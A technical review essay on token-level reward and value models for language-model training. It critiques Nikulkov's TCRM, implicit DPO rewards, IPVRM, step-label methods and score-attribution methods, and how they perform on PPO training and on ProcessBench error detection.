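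| Time spent updating the value model | 12.4 s | 13.0 s | 0 s |

The frozen version reduced peak memory by 27% and step time by 19%. Nearly all the time saved came from not updating a value model. LoRA saved as much memory but made each step 2% slower, which Nikulkov attributes to an inefficient implementation.

To compare the resulting policies, he had Gemini 3 Pro judge their responses to 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. It chose the TCRM-trained policy's response in 33.7% of cases and the control policy's in 34.3%. The rest were ties or verdicts that changed with the order. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.85). Nikulkov describes the two policies as statistically equivalent, but a nonsignificant difference doesn't establish equivalence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in the control policy's favor to 5 points in TCRM's.

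The judge also compared the control with the LoRA version, not the frozen one. The evidence that the faster, frozen version preserves quality is that a separate reward model scored its responses similarly to the control's on 1,000 held-out prompts. The frozen version reached those scores with 26% less KL divergence from the original policy. Nikulkov suggests that a fixed value model avoids the noise from imperfect updates.

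### Why PPO did not test the increments

The PPO result may look like evidence that TCRM's increments identify good and bad tokens. The settings prevent this. PPO implementations usually calculate advantages with a method called generalized advantage estimation. If d(t) is the change in value at token t, the estimated advantage is

d(t) + γλ × d(t+1) + (γλ)² × d(t+2) + ...

up to the last token, where the actual final reward replaces the value model's prediction. The setting γ discounts later rewards, and λ controls how much weight later changes get. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, a token's advantage is its increment. Nikulkov set both to 1. All the changes then count equally, the intermediate scores cancel, and only two numbers remain:

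advantage = final reward − score before the token

The response to "What is seven times eight?" had scores of 0.4, 0.1, 1.9, 1.8 and 2.3. From the second token on, the two settings of λ give these advantages:

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| is | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| 56 | +1.8 | +2.2 |
| . | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| end of sequence | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The score fell at "is", so with λ = 0 PPO would make that token less likely. With λ = 1, "is" gets a large positive advantage because the response ended well. The score at "is" then doesn't affect that token's advantage, and PPO only subtracts it from the final reward to compute the advantage of the next token.

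A number used in this way is called a baseline, and even a bad one leaves the average update unchanged, as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain. The update for each token is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by its advantage. If every possible token has the same number b subtracted, the average effect of that subtraction is b times

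sum of probability × gradient of log-probability = sum of gradient of probability = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total amount. Han and Hu show this for a baseline that depends on the prompt. The same argument applies at each token to a baseline that depends on the prefix, because the prefix is fixed before the policy chooses the token.

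A better baseline still makes the updates less noisy. With these settings, the average squared advantage is essentially the mean squared gap between the intermediate scores and the final reward. On the Skywork data, this mean was 13.6 for the ordinary Llama reward model and 1.2 for TCRM, so TCRM should be a much better baseline. The experiment supports the more limited claim that TCRM's scores are accurate enough to reduce noise, even after the policy has changed somewhat.

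The argument about baselines is only approximate in practice, because PPO limits how much weight a token's probability ratio can have. Han and Hu show that such limits make the average update depend on the baseline. Nikulkov split each batch into four parts and updated the policy after each, so some ratios would have moved away from 1 and the limits could have taken effect. A very poor baseline could then have distorted the average update as well as adding noise.

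The comparison doesn't include a run with a frozen ordinary reward model as the value model. If that run had done nearly as well, we could conclude little about TCRM from the result. Another of Nikulkov's experiments suggests that PPO can tolerate an inaccurate value model in this setup. He froze the policy for the first 25 steps to give an ordinary value model time to become accurate. The policy ended up worse than without the delay, so learning from poor value estimates during those steps was better than not learning.

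Matching an ordinary value model is also weak evidence of token-level accuracy. *TPPO* (2026), which studies PPO on reasoning tasks, finds that standard value models fail to track how the value changes from one token to the next. Running Nikulkov's experiment with λ = 0 would test TCRM's increments, since the advantages would then come only from them.

### Pretrain Value, Not Reward

The method in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026), from researchers at Microsoft and Fudan University, depends more heavily on token-level values. It trains a value model before reinforcement learning, freezes it, and uses no reward model while training the policy.

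The value model learns from complete responses, each with one score. The scores can come from annotations or a reward model, or be +1 for a chosen response and −1 for a rejected one. A one-step temporal-difference loss, similar to TCRM's smoothness term, passes the scores back to earlier tokens. Unlike TCRM, the model also takes as input some of a policy's other answers, which are meant to indicate how that policy tends to behave.

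During policy training, Huang and colleagues set each token's advantage to the predicted value once that token is in place. They don't subtract the value of the preceding prefix or use a final reward. By the argument about baselines, leaving out the subtraction adds noise but doesn't change the average update. The policy therefore learns from the difference between the value after the chosen token and the average value after the alternatives, which is the increment. If the increments were meaningless, this method shouldn't improve the policy.

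It does improve the policy. Huang and colleagues compared it with PPO on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks where a language model judges responses to general instructions.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before training | PPO | Frozen value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 36.3 | 39.2 |
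| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 42.6 |

The results have no error bars, and the advantage over PPO is tiny for the base model. But the improvement over the starting model is better evidence that the increments are informative than anything in Nikulkov's PPO experiment. For the 8B base model, the method also used 23% less memory than PPO and 32% less time per step. These savings are similar in kind to TCRM's, but the time saving is larger, partly because the method doesn't run a reward model.

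Huang and colleagues argue that training a value model during PPO is redundant because it adds no new preference labels. They call pretraining the value model "informationally equivalent" and support this with a lemma that the two ways of estimating the value give similar updates if both estimates are already close to the true value for the current policy. That condition is hard to guarantee for a frozen model, because the value depends on how the current policy continues a prefix. PPO's rollouts provide that information, even though they provide no new labels. In the tree, the value after token A fell from 3 to 1 when the policy changed, although the rewards for complete responses stayed the same. Huang and colleagues accept that a fixed value model may fail when the policy changes greatly, and suggest refreshing it periodically with new preference data.

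On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the pretrained Llama 3 8B value model gave the better response the higher value 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the value model from PPO. On Helpful-Harmless prompts, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. These comparisons give the pretrained model an advantage, because PPO trains its value model only on the current policy's responses, while the test pairs come from other models. The 68.1% figure uses the average value over all tokens in a response, so it can't be compared with TCRM's midpoint accuracy.

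The paper's example of token-level feedback raises doubts about individual values. The example question is whether Beijing, "as an island", is in Asia. One response begins "Beijing is not an island" and the other "Beijing is an island". Huang and colleagues point out that "not" has a high value of 0.21 in the correct response, while "is" has a low value of −0.62 in the wrong one. But the two responses are identical up to and including "is", which has a value of −0.26 in the correct response. A causal model given the same input should assign the same value to both. The difference could come from the additional policy answers the model takes in, if these differed between the two responses. Whatever the cause, the low value of "is" can't be a reaction to the false claim, because the claim comes only in the words after it.

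## What other methods produce scores at every position?

TCRM trains a scalar head to predict the final score from every prefix. Other methods take their scores from a language model's token probabilities, link neighboring scores, use step labels, or divide up a final score after the response is complete. Some of the resulting scores are not predictions, and others predict something other than the expected final reward.

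### Scores from token probabilities

An implicit reward compares two copies of a language model. Training changes one copy and leaves the other, the reference model, as it was. The reward of a token is

β × log(trained model's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token)

where the positive constant β sets the scale. Adding up these rewards from the first token gives a score for every prefix, and the sum over the whole response is the final score. If training raises the probability of "56" after "It is" from 0.6 to 0.9, "56" has a reward of 0.41 with β = 1.

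Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the final scores of two responses into the Bradley-Terry loss, so it needs only preference pairs. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that after ideal training, each token's reward would be the change in value from one prefix to the next, if all the reward arrives at the end. This value is defined for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to solutions labeled correct or incorrect, by training σ(final score) to match the label.

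They also prove that the score of a prefix equals

β × ln E[e^(final score / β)]

where the expectation is over the reference model's continuations. The proof is short. Dividing the final score by β and exponentiating gives the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. When we average this ratio over the reference model's continuations, the reference probabilities of the continuations cancel. The trained model's probabilities remain, and they add up to 1. That leaves the ratio for the prefix, and β times its logarithm is the prefix's score.

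This is the same formula as in the entropy-regularized process reward model, with η = 1/β, so it is close to the ordinary average only when β is large, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation. In the tree, where the expected final rewards were 3 after token A and 1 after token B, β = 0.1 gives 3.97 and 1.93, close to the best possible outcomes of 4 and 2. (These figures leave out a constant that is the same for the whole prompt.)

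Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05. If success had a final score of 1 and failure a score of 0, a prefix with a 1% chance of success would score 0.77. They consider it an advantage that the score lies between the average and the maximum, because rollouts from a weak policy underestimate what a prefix could lead to. This supports using the score to measure a prefix's potential, but not to predict what the policy will do.

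In their experiments, the implicit reward was better than Math-Shepherd, which labels steps with rollouts, at choosing the best of 64 solutions to MATH benchmark problems. According to the abstract, the implicit reward used less than 1/38 as much training data, but the body gives a similar figure, 38.8, as a ratio of computation. Also training it on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further.

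### The allocation problem

The proof holds for any trained model, even a bad one, so it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. It relates a prefix's score to the final scores of all its continuations, almost none of which are in the training data.

Gao and colleagues object that training leaves the token rewards "weakly identified". As with ordinary reward models, the loss constrains only their total, so the model could give all of the reward to "It" or all of it to "56".

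The problem comes from missing data. If training determined the final score of every possible response, it would also determine the trained model's probabilities, and therefore every token's reward. Suppose "It is" can continue only with "56", for a final score of 2.3, or "54", for a final score of −1.7, and the reference model gives "56" a probability of 0.9. With β = 1, the rewards must be 0.10 for "56" and −3.90 for "54", fairly close to the advantages of 0.4 and −3.6 from the ordinary average. An ordinary scalar head doesn't link positions this way, so even complete data would not determine its intermediate scores. This may be why the implicit reward ranked half-finished responses much better than ordinary reward models did in Nikulkov's comparison.

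With only a few responses per prompt, however, the allocation depends mostly on how the model generalizes. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that it generalizes poorly. The paper compares five kinds of reward model on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. For choosing the best of 128 complete solutions, the implicit reward was at least as good as an ordinary outcome reward model, with 53.0% against 49.2% for one base model and 45.8% against 45.6% for another. But in beam search, which repeatedly keeps the most promising partial solutions and extends them, the implicit reward had the lowest accuracy of the five in all twelve settings, including one where it reached 47.5% against the outcome model's 58.1%. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who reimplemented the implicit reward themselves.

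The tokens with the largest rewards also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward gets closer to the final ranking as training proceeds, but that the top fifth still overlaps only partly with the final top fifth.

### Wording instead of meaning

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained implicit rewards and scalar heads on the same data and found a further weakness in the implicit rewards. In one experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the scalar heads were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were only about 2%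 accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit rewards were usually scoring disagreement above agreement.

Their explanation is that a scalar head scores a hidden state, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, while an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making one word for agreement more likely can make its synonyms less likely.

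They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit rewards do worse because the model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained a model to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the scalar head's 98.0%, but couldn't generate any valid routes.

When Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on math and code, implicit rewards did as well as scalar heads or better, so the weakness doesn't extend to every kind of new data. They used models of up to 8B parameters and studied complete responses, not how the reward is divided among tokens. But if the total reward depends on wording, a large reward on one token may show only that the token was common in preferred responses.

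### Training the ratio at every prefix

Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but apply the loss at every position, using the correctness of the final answer as the label. Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) first divides the sum by the number of tokens, because the sum tends to grow with length:

v(t) = (β / t) × sum of the first t log-ratios

The loss at each position is

−log σ(v(t) − m) if the final answer is correct

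−log σ(−v(t) − m) if it is incorrect

and training minimizes the average over all positions. The margin m is a positive constant that pushes scores above m in successful solutions and below −m in unsuccessful ones.

Like the balanced training data described earlier, the margin keeps σ(v(t)) from being a calibrated probability. Suppose a prefix leads to a correct answer 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when σ(v(t)) is 0.80 without a margin, and when it is 0.90 with a margin of 1, a value chosen for illustration. The ranking of prefixes stays the same, but the scores exaggerate how certain the outcome is.

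Even without the margin and the balancing, the score cannot always be read as a probability, as Gao and colleagues say it could, because it is based on a ratio. If the policy solves an easy problem nine times in ten whatever its first token, a calibrated score has to be above 50% after every first token. The trained model would then have to give every first token a higher probability than the reference model does, which is impossible because each model's probabilities add up to 1.

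For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues use changes in the sum before dividing by length. These changes are hard to interpret as increments. If v stays at 1.5 from token 10 to token 11, the sum rises from 15 to 16.5, so a token that left the prospects unchanged appears to add 1.5. The changes are more useful for comparing possible next tokens after the same prefix, because they all start from the same sum. For this comparison, the log-ratio is more practical than a scalar head because one pass scores every token in the vocabulary.

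With Qwen3 0.6B, using IPVRM to choose among several solutions gave 28.1% accuracy, compared with 26.3% for Yuan and colleagues' method and 25.1% for a DPO model. Policies trained with IPVRM averaged 16.3% on reasoning problems, compared with 14.0% for those trained with the DPO model.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, make a similar objection to token-level versions of DPO, which they say only redistribute a signal about the whole response. Their method uses preference pairs and applies the Bradley-Terry model at each position t:

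P(chosen token beats rejected token) = σ(Q(chosen) − Q(rejected))

Q is the expected reward after adding the token, if the reference policy writes the rest. The two tokens being compared are at the same position but follow different prefixes, so the method corrects for how good each prefix already was. Otherwise, a token could get credit for an advantage gained earlier in the response. The paper reports better results than DPO on instruction following and summarization. But token 30 of one response may have nothing to do with token 30 of the other, so the method relies on averaging over many pairs.

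### One outcome for every prefix, or for their average?

IPVRM and TCRM's lookahead term both compare every prefix of a response with the same outcome. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, argue that this is a mistake. They train a value model to steer a policy as it writes, by multiplying the probability of each likely next token by e^(β × value). An existing reward model supplies a final score R for each training response, so they need no step labels. They compare two losses:

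per-prefix loss = average over t of (V(t) − R)²

aggregate loss = (average over t of V(t) − R)²

They say the per-prefix loss gives all prefixes the same target regardless of what each contributed. It also uses the result of a single continuation, although a value should be an average over many continuations. The aggregate loss requires only that the values in a response average R, so the values can differ between tokens.

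They steered two small models on 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions. The table shows the average scores from a separate reward model, where higher is better.

| Value model | Qwen3 1.7B, harmful requests | Qwen3 1.7B, instructions | Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests | Llama 3.2 1B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.47 | 1.81 | −21.17 | −17.96 |
| Per-prefix loss | 12.99 | 3.13 | −6.37 | −12.43 |
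| Aggregate loss | 16.25 | 5.53 | −3.78 | −8.52 |

They are right that one outcome is a noisy target. But the per-prefix loss is a squared error, so it is lowest when each prefix's score equals the average outcome after that prefix. In the tree, those averages are 3 after A and 1 after B, so the loss doesn't require every prefix to have the same value.

The aggregate loss doesn't determine these values. Responses that begin with A have two positions to average and end with a reward of 4 or 0. A value of 0 after A, followed by 8 or 0 at the end, fits perfectly. So does a value of 100 after A, followed by −92 or −100. The correct values, 3 followed by 4 or 0, don't fit because they average 3.5 and 1.5 instead of 4 and 0. The aggregate loss therefore has the same allocation problem as implicit rewards, and it also penalizes the correct values.

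Even when each response has only one overall score, a model trained on many responses can learn which kinds of text usually accompany high scores. Similarly, we could work out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals, given enough different baskets. The model's score for each part of a response estimates that part's contribution to the average, not the final reward.

The better steering results could come from informative contributions or just from larger differences between values, which steer the policy more strongly at the same β. In the perfect fit with 8 and 0, the values at the last token differ by twice as much as the rewards. Comparing the two losses at the same divergence from the original policy would help distinguish these explanations.

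Hu and colleagues also report that models trained with the per-prefix loss give nearly uniform values after the first few positions, while those trained with the aggregate loss give lower values to passages that reduce a response's quality. Flat values are correct if the opening settles the outcome, as a refusal often does, and this may apply here because the training data include a safety dataset. It would be a fault if the values stayed flat through a damaged passage, perhaps caused by the model memorizing outcomes. The loss doesn't inherently cause this fault, since Nikulkov's lookahead term alone made midpoint scores much better at ranking responses.

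The per-prefix loss is better for predicting the expected final reward. Hu and colleagues' results favor the aggregate loss for steering, but they come from two small models and a few hundred prompts.

### Linking scores to their neighbors

In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) train neighboring scores to agree more closely when the next token was likely. They start from the averaging rule that defines a martingale, which implies that a nearly certain token should barely change the value.

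Their method needs preference pairs and a language model that estimates how likely each token was. It first converts the score at each position into a number c(k) between 0 and 1, by subtracting the average score of the other response in the pair and applying σ. For each pair of neighboring positions in a chosen response, the added loss is

−p(k) × [c(k) × log c(k−1) + c(k−1) × log c(k)]

where p(k) is the probability of token k. The factors in front of the logarithms act as fixed weights. For a rejected response, 1 − c replaces c throughout. The loss therefore pushes all the scores in a chosen response up and all those in a rejected one down, most strongly where the next token was likely and the neighboring score already agrees with the label.

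This differs from the expected final reward in three ways. First, the target is a preference label rather than a final score.

The second is that the loss counts a token's probability twice, once through how often the token appears in the data and again through the weight the loss gives it. Suppose the policy follows "It is" with "56" 90% of the time and with "54" otherwise, and labelers prefer exactly the responses with "56". The average label after "It is" is 0.9. But the loss gives "56" a weight of 0.9 and "54" a weight of only 0.1. The share of "54" in the total weight falls from 10% to 1.2%, so the score that minimizes the loss rises to about 0.99. The score then mostly reflects what happens if the response continues in the most likely way.

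The third is that weighting by the neighboring score reinforces the model's existing scores. For example, if every c in a stretch of filler is 0.6 and labelers prefer 60% of the responses, the weights are 0.6 for chosen responses and 0.4 for rejected ones, so the best new score is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. Once the neighbors reach 0.69, the best score is 0.77, and so on towards 1. The Bradley-Terry loss makes up 90% of the total loss and limits this drift for final scores, but it doesn't apply directly to earlier ones.

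With a 2B base model and 40,000 training pairs, the method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 73.0% to 75.8%. This shows that the extra loss can improve final scores, but because the benchmark tests complete responses, it doesn't show that the intermediate scores are accurate.

### Adding step labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, apply temporal differences to the steps of a solution. They use a label for whether each step is correct. In the one-step version, the target for a step before the last is

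reward for the step + γ × score at the next step

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where γ is again the discount. A correct step has a reward between 1 and 2, and an incorrect one between −10 and 0, depending on its length.

Adding a reward for length and correctness makes the target differ from the expected final reward. Limiting the target's range has an even larger effect. If the next score is a probability, it can't be negative, so every correct step before the last has a target of 1, regardless of its length or what follows. An incorrect step has a target of 0 unless its penalty is small. If the training code follows the published formulas, the one-step version therefore learns little more than the step labels. In the two- and three-step versions, a correct step can also get a target of 0 if a heavily penalized error soon follows.

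The paper reports gains of up to 6.6% in choosing among complete solutions and up to 23.7% in tree search. It also reports more consistent scores from step to step, with an average temporal-difference error of 0.174, compared with 0.281 for an ordinary process reward model. The lower error isn't strong evidence that the scores are accurate, because the model is trained to reduce it.

Conditional Reward Modeling, the method that Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared with implicit rewards, builds a relationship between steps into the score itself. At each step, the model estimates h(t), the chance that this step makes the first fatal error, given that no earlier step did. The chance that the solution has survived so far is

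S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × ... × (1 − h(t))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). These rewards add up to log S(t) and can't be positive, so the score never recovers after falling.

Training raises S at the last step of a correct solution and lowers it at the last step of an incorrect one. The decrease could be assigned to any step, which is the allocation problem again. A further loss solves this by using the position of the first wrong step as a label, so the method needs more information than the final outcome.

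The paper describes S(t) as the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer, but this is true only at the last step. If each of ten steps has a 10% chance of a fatal error, the chance of success at the start is 35%. S ignores errors that are still to come, so it starts at 100%, falls to 59% after five steps and reaches 35% only at the end. The expected final reward would stay at 35% throughout if the steps gave no further evidence about whether they were correct.

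S(t) can still be useful for comparing partial solutions with similar amounts of work left. Conditional Reward Modeling reached 63.0% in the beam search comparison, versus 58.1% for the outcome model, 58.0% for an ordinary process reward model, and 47.5% for the implicit reward. Since the ordinary process reward model also uses step labels, those labels alone don't explain the improvement.

### Dividing up a known score

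A different group of methods waits for a score and then divides it among the tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much information the last token takes from each earlier one. If a(i) is the weight on token i, the method adds

a(i) × final score

to that token's reward. This needs only an ordinary reward model, trained on preference pairs. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance and instead uses Shapley values from game theory. To calculate these, we add the parts of a response in every possible order and average how much each part changes the score.

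Attention weights can't be negative, so every token gets a reward with the same sign as the final score. But the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. If we subtract 3 from all the scores for a prompt, a final score of 2.3 becomes −0.7, and every token in the response is scored as harmful instead of helpful.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how much the score would change if an uninformative padding token replaced each token. Testing every replacement would take one pass per token, so they use a linear approximation that needs only one forward and one backward pass. If I(i) is the estimated change for token i and R is the score of its step, the token's reward is

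R + 0.5 × R × |I(i)| / (sum of |I| over the step)

The method needs no new training or labels, but it does need an existing process reward model.

Because the formula takes absolute values, it rewards influence in either direction. Suppose a step has a score of 0.8, and three tokens have estimated effects of +0.5, −0.4 and +0.1. Their rewards are 1.00, 0.96 and 0.84, so the token that lowered the score gets more than the one that raised it slightly. Wu and colleagues tried a version that keeps the signs, but it did worse in training.

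Adding these rewards to outcome-based training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, from 28.8% to 40.3%. The baseline also had no process reward model, so part of the gain may come from the step scores rather than from dividing them among tokens.

Attention weights and estimated effects don't predict how an unfinished response will end. The attention method needs the whole response to divide the score, and Wu and colleagues' method needs the whole step. Because later text affects how the score is divided, two responses with the same opening can get different rewards for it, which can't happen in a reward trajectory.

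## Can a trajectory show where a response went wrong?

If a reward model predicts the final score at every token, that prediction should fall where a response goes wrong. Nikulkov illustrates this with ten responses to three prompts, then tests TCRM on a benchmark of math solutions with known errors.

### Ten example responses

The first prompt is a request for the first ten numbers of the Fibonacci sequence. One response has 10 in place of 8: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34. An ordinary reward model gives this response a noisy trajectory. TCRM's score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers over the numbers that follow.

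A prediction of the final reward should recover at the 13, which made it more likely that the list would contain only one mistake. After the 10, the response could have continued with 15, the sum of 5 and 10, and the remaining numbers would have been wrong too. A score for whether everything so far is correct would have stayed low.

Another response lists the ten numbers correctly but adds an eleventh, and TCRM's score falls when the list continues past the tenth. A good prediction should fall at the comma after the tenth number, because the comma makes an eleventh almost certain. The biggest drop can therefore come just before the error.

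The second prompt asks for the capital of Italy. The scores come from a TCRM built on Qwen3 32B.

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Rome | Highest final score of the five |
| It is Rome | Falls at first, then rises sharply at the answer |
| Rome, also known as The Eternal City | Falls after "Rome", then partly recovers |
| Rome, GA | Falls after "Rome" |
| Rome, also known as The City of Love | Falls after "Rome" |

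Some of these falls don't mark an error, so treating every fall as one would flag two correct answers. "It is" is harmless, and Nikulkov attributes the fall there to a preference for direct answers. The true nickname also lowers the score at first. The third and fifth responses are identical up to "The", so the causal mask gives them the same scores up to that point, and only later words can distinguish the true nickname from the wrong one.

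The problem in the third prompt is to find x, given that x + y = 3 and x is greater than y by 1. The wrong solution goes from 2y = 2 to y = 2 in step 3 and ends with x = 3. Nikulkov's σ-transformed step scores stay flat through the first two steps and drop sharply at step 3. Within that step, the token scores drop where the error appears.

The correct solution is identical until it gives y = 1 instead of y = 2. Both solutions have the same score before that number, so the difference in score right after it can come only from the choice between 1 and 2. A drop within one trajectory is harder to interpret because it also depends on how accurate the earlier score was.

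Nikulkov chose these examples, and they don't show how often a drop marks an error or how often an error causes no drop. Measuring those rates requires many responses in which people have marked the errors.

### What ProcessBench measures

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the whole solution as correct. Three annotators had to agree on each label. If no three agreed after five had labeled a solution, the researchers dropped it, which happened to about 30% of solutions.

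A model has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. If a is its accuracy on flawed solutions and b its accuracy on correct ones, its F1 score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that never reports an error has a = 0 and so an F1 of 0. A model with a = 30% and b = 90% has an F1 of 45, and so does one with 45% on both. A guesser that calls a quarter of nine-step solutions correct and picks a random step as the error in the rest would have an F1 of about 12.5.

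The benchmark is strict because one false alarm can make a model fail a whole solution. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of correct steps and catches 70% of the first errors it reaches. It would accept a correct nine-step solution 39% of the time. If the first error were in step 5, it would catch that error without flagging any of the four earlier steps 46% of the time. Its F1 would be only 42, although most of its judgments of single steps would be right.

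### From trajectory to verdict

To get a verdict from a trajectory, Nikulkov takes the score at the line break that ends each step and subtracts the score at the end of the previous step. For the first step, he subtracts the score at its first token. The step counts as correct if the change is above a threshold. With invented scores, and a score of 2.0 at the first token, the wrong algebra solution might look like this:

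| Step | Score at end | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

A threshold of −1 correctly flags step 3. A threshold of −0.1 would flag step 2, and a threshold of −3 would miss the error.

He also tried applying σ to the scores first, then taking either their difference or their ratio. These versions are less sensitive to changes between very high scores, and they depend on the prompt's arbitrary constant, which cancels in the difference between raw scores. For each model, he chose the rule and threshold with the best F1 on GSM8K and used them on the other three sets. Zheng and colleagues chose thresholds in the same way for models that output scores.

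Another approach sets a threshold on the score itself instead of on its change. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) flags the first step at which the estimated probability of a valid prefix falls below 0.5. This works for a model trained to judge validity, but a model that predicts success might score a hard problem below 0.5 from the start, which would cause a false alarm at step 1.

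### How well TCRM finds wrong steps

For this test, Nikulkov trained a separate TCRM on math solutions labeled only by their final answers, the same data that the implicit reward models used. All the models in the table are based on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column leaves out GSM8K because he used it to choose the rules and thresholds.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Average without GSM8K |
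|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCRM, math data | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 | 36.9 |
| Implicit reward | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 | 33.6 |
| Implicit reward, no reference model | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 | 37.8 |
| Attention redistribution | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| TCRM, general preferences | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |

TCRM has the highest average, so Nikulkov claims state-of-the-art performance among models trained only on outcomes. But it leads the implicit reward by only 1.7 points. If each model were about equally accurate on flawed and correct solutions, the limited number of solutions alone would give each average a standard error of about 0.9 points, not counting any variation from training.

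TCRM's lead also depends on GSM8K. On the other three sets, the implicit reward without a reference model, which uses only the trained model's token probabilities, averages 37.8 to TCRM's 36.9. On Omni-MATH, the implicit reward leads 36.7 to 28.3. TCRM's F1 of 28.3 there means its accuracy was 28.3% or lower on at least one of the two groups of solutions, flawed or correct.

Nikulkov applied the attention method to the math-trained TCRM itself. The same network has an F1 of 44.9 when the verdicts come from its intermediate scores and 24.7 when they come from dividing up its final score by attention weight. The intermediate scores therefore contain information about errors that the attention method doesn't recover.

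The last row gives reason for caution about using a general reward model to find errors. This TCRM was good at ranking half-finished responses, and its training data included plenty of math, yet its F1 on Omni-MATH is only a few points above the guesser's. Predicting which of two responses people will prefer is evidently much easier than finding a wrong step. Nikulkov doesn't report a ProcessBench score for the 32B model behind the Rome examples.

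The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary reward model trained on the same math data, so we can't tell how much of the 44.9 comes from the TCRM loss and how much from the data.

### The gap to models trained on step labels

A 72B Qwen model trained on step labels averages 78.3. Its size explains little of the difference, since the 7B version reaches 73.5. But both start from Qwen2.5-Math, which is specialized in math, unlike Llama 3.1 8B.

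A closer comparison is LCA, a method from Jia and colleagues that gives each prefix a probability p(t) of containing an error. It trains a weighted average of these probabilities, with weights proportional to e^(p(t)/α), to predict whether the final answer is wrong. Higher probabilities get more weight because one wrong step is enough to make a solution wrong. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 and α = 1, the weighted average is 0.65, between the plain average of 0.5 and the maximum of 0.9. Using the maximum alone failed in their early experiments because the model then made meaningful predictions only at the last step.

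On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LCA averages 40.2, compared with 32.5 for the implicit reward on the same data. In the earlier comparison, the model trained from the same base on human step labels scored 56.5. The training solutions were different, so not all of the 16-point difference comes from the labels.

One reason that final answers are a poor substitute for step labels is that a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. In ProcessBench, this is rare for easy problems and common for hard ones:

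| Set | Solutions with a right answer that contain a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

These solutions make up about a third of the flawed solutions in the Omni-MATH set. Even a perfect value function would miss some of their errors, because an error does not always lower the chance of success.

Errors on very hard problems can also be difficult to learn from outcomes. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that with outcome labels alone, a step can be tested only by a difference in the outcomes that follow it. Suppose a policy succeeds 12% of the time after a correct step and 8% after a wrong one. The difference would reach two standard errors with about 450 solutions of each kind. If the success rates were 90% and 10%, one or two of each would be enough.

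Jia and colleagues' smaller experiment suggests that the choice of outcome label matters. They trained Qwen3 4B on solutions with human step labels, but reduced those labels to a single one per solution that recorded whether any step was wrong. At the best value of α they tried, the model almost matched one trained on every step label. A label for whether a solution contains any error may therefore be nearly enough to train a model to locate the error, but a label for whether the final answer is right is not.

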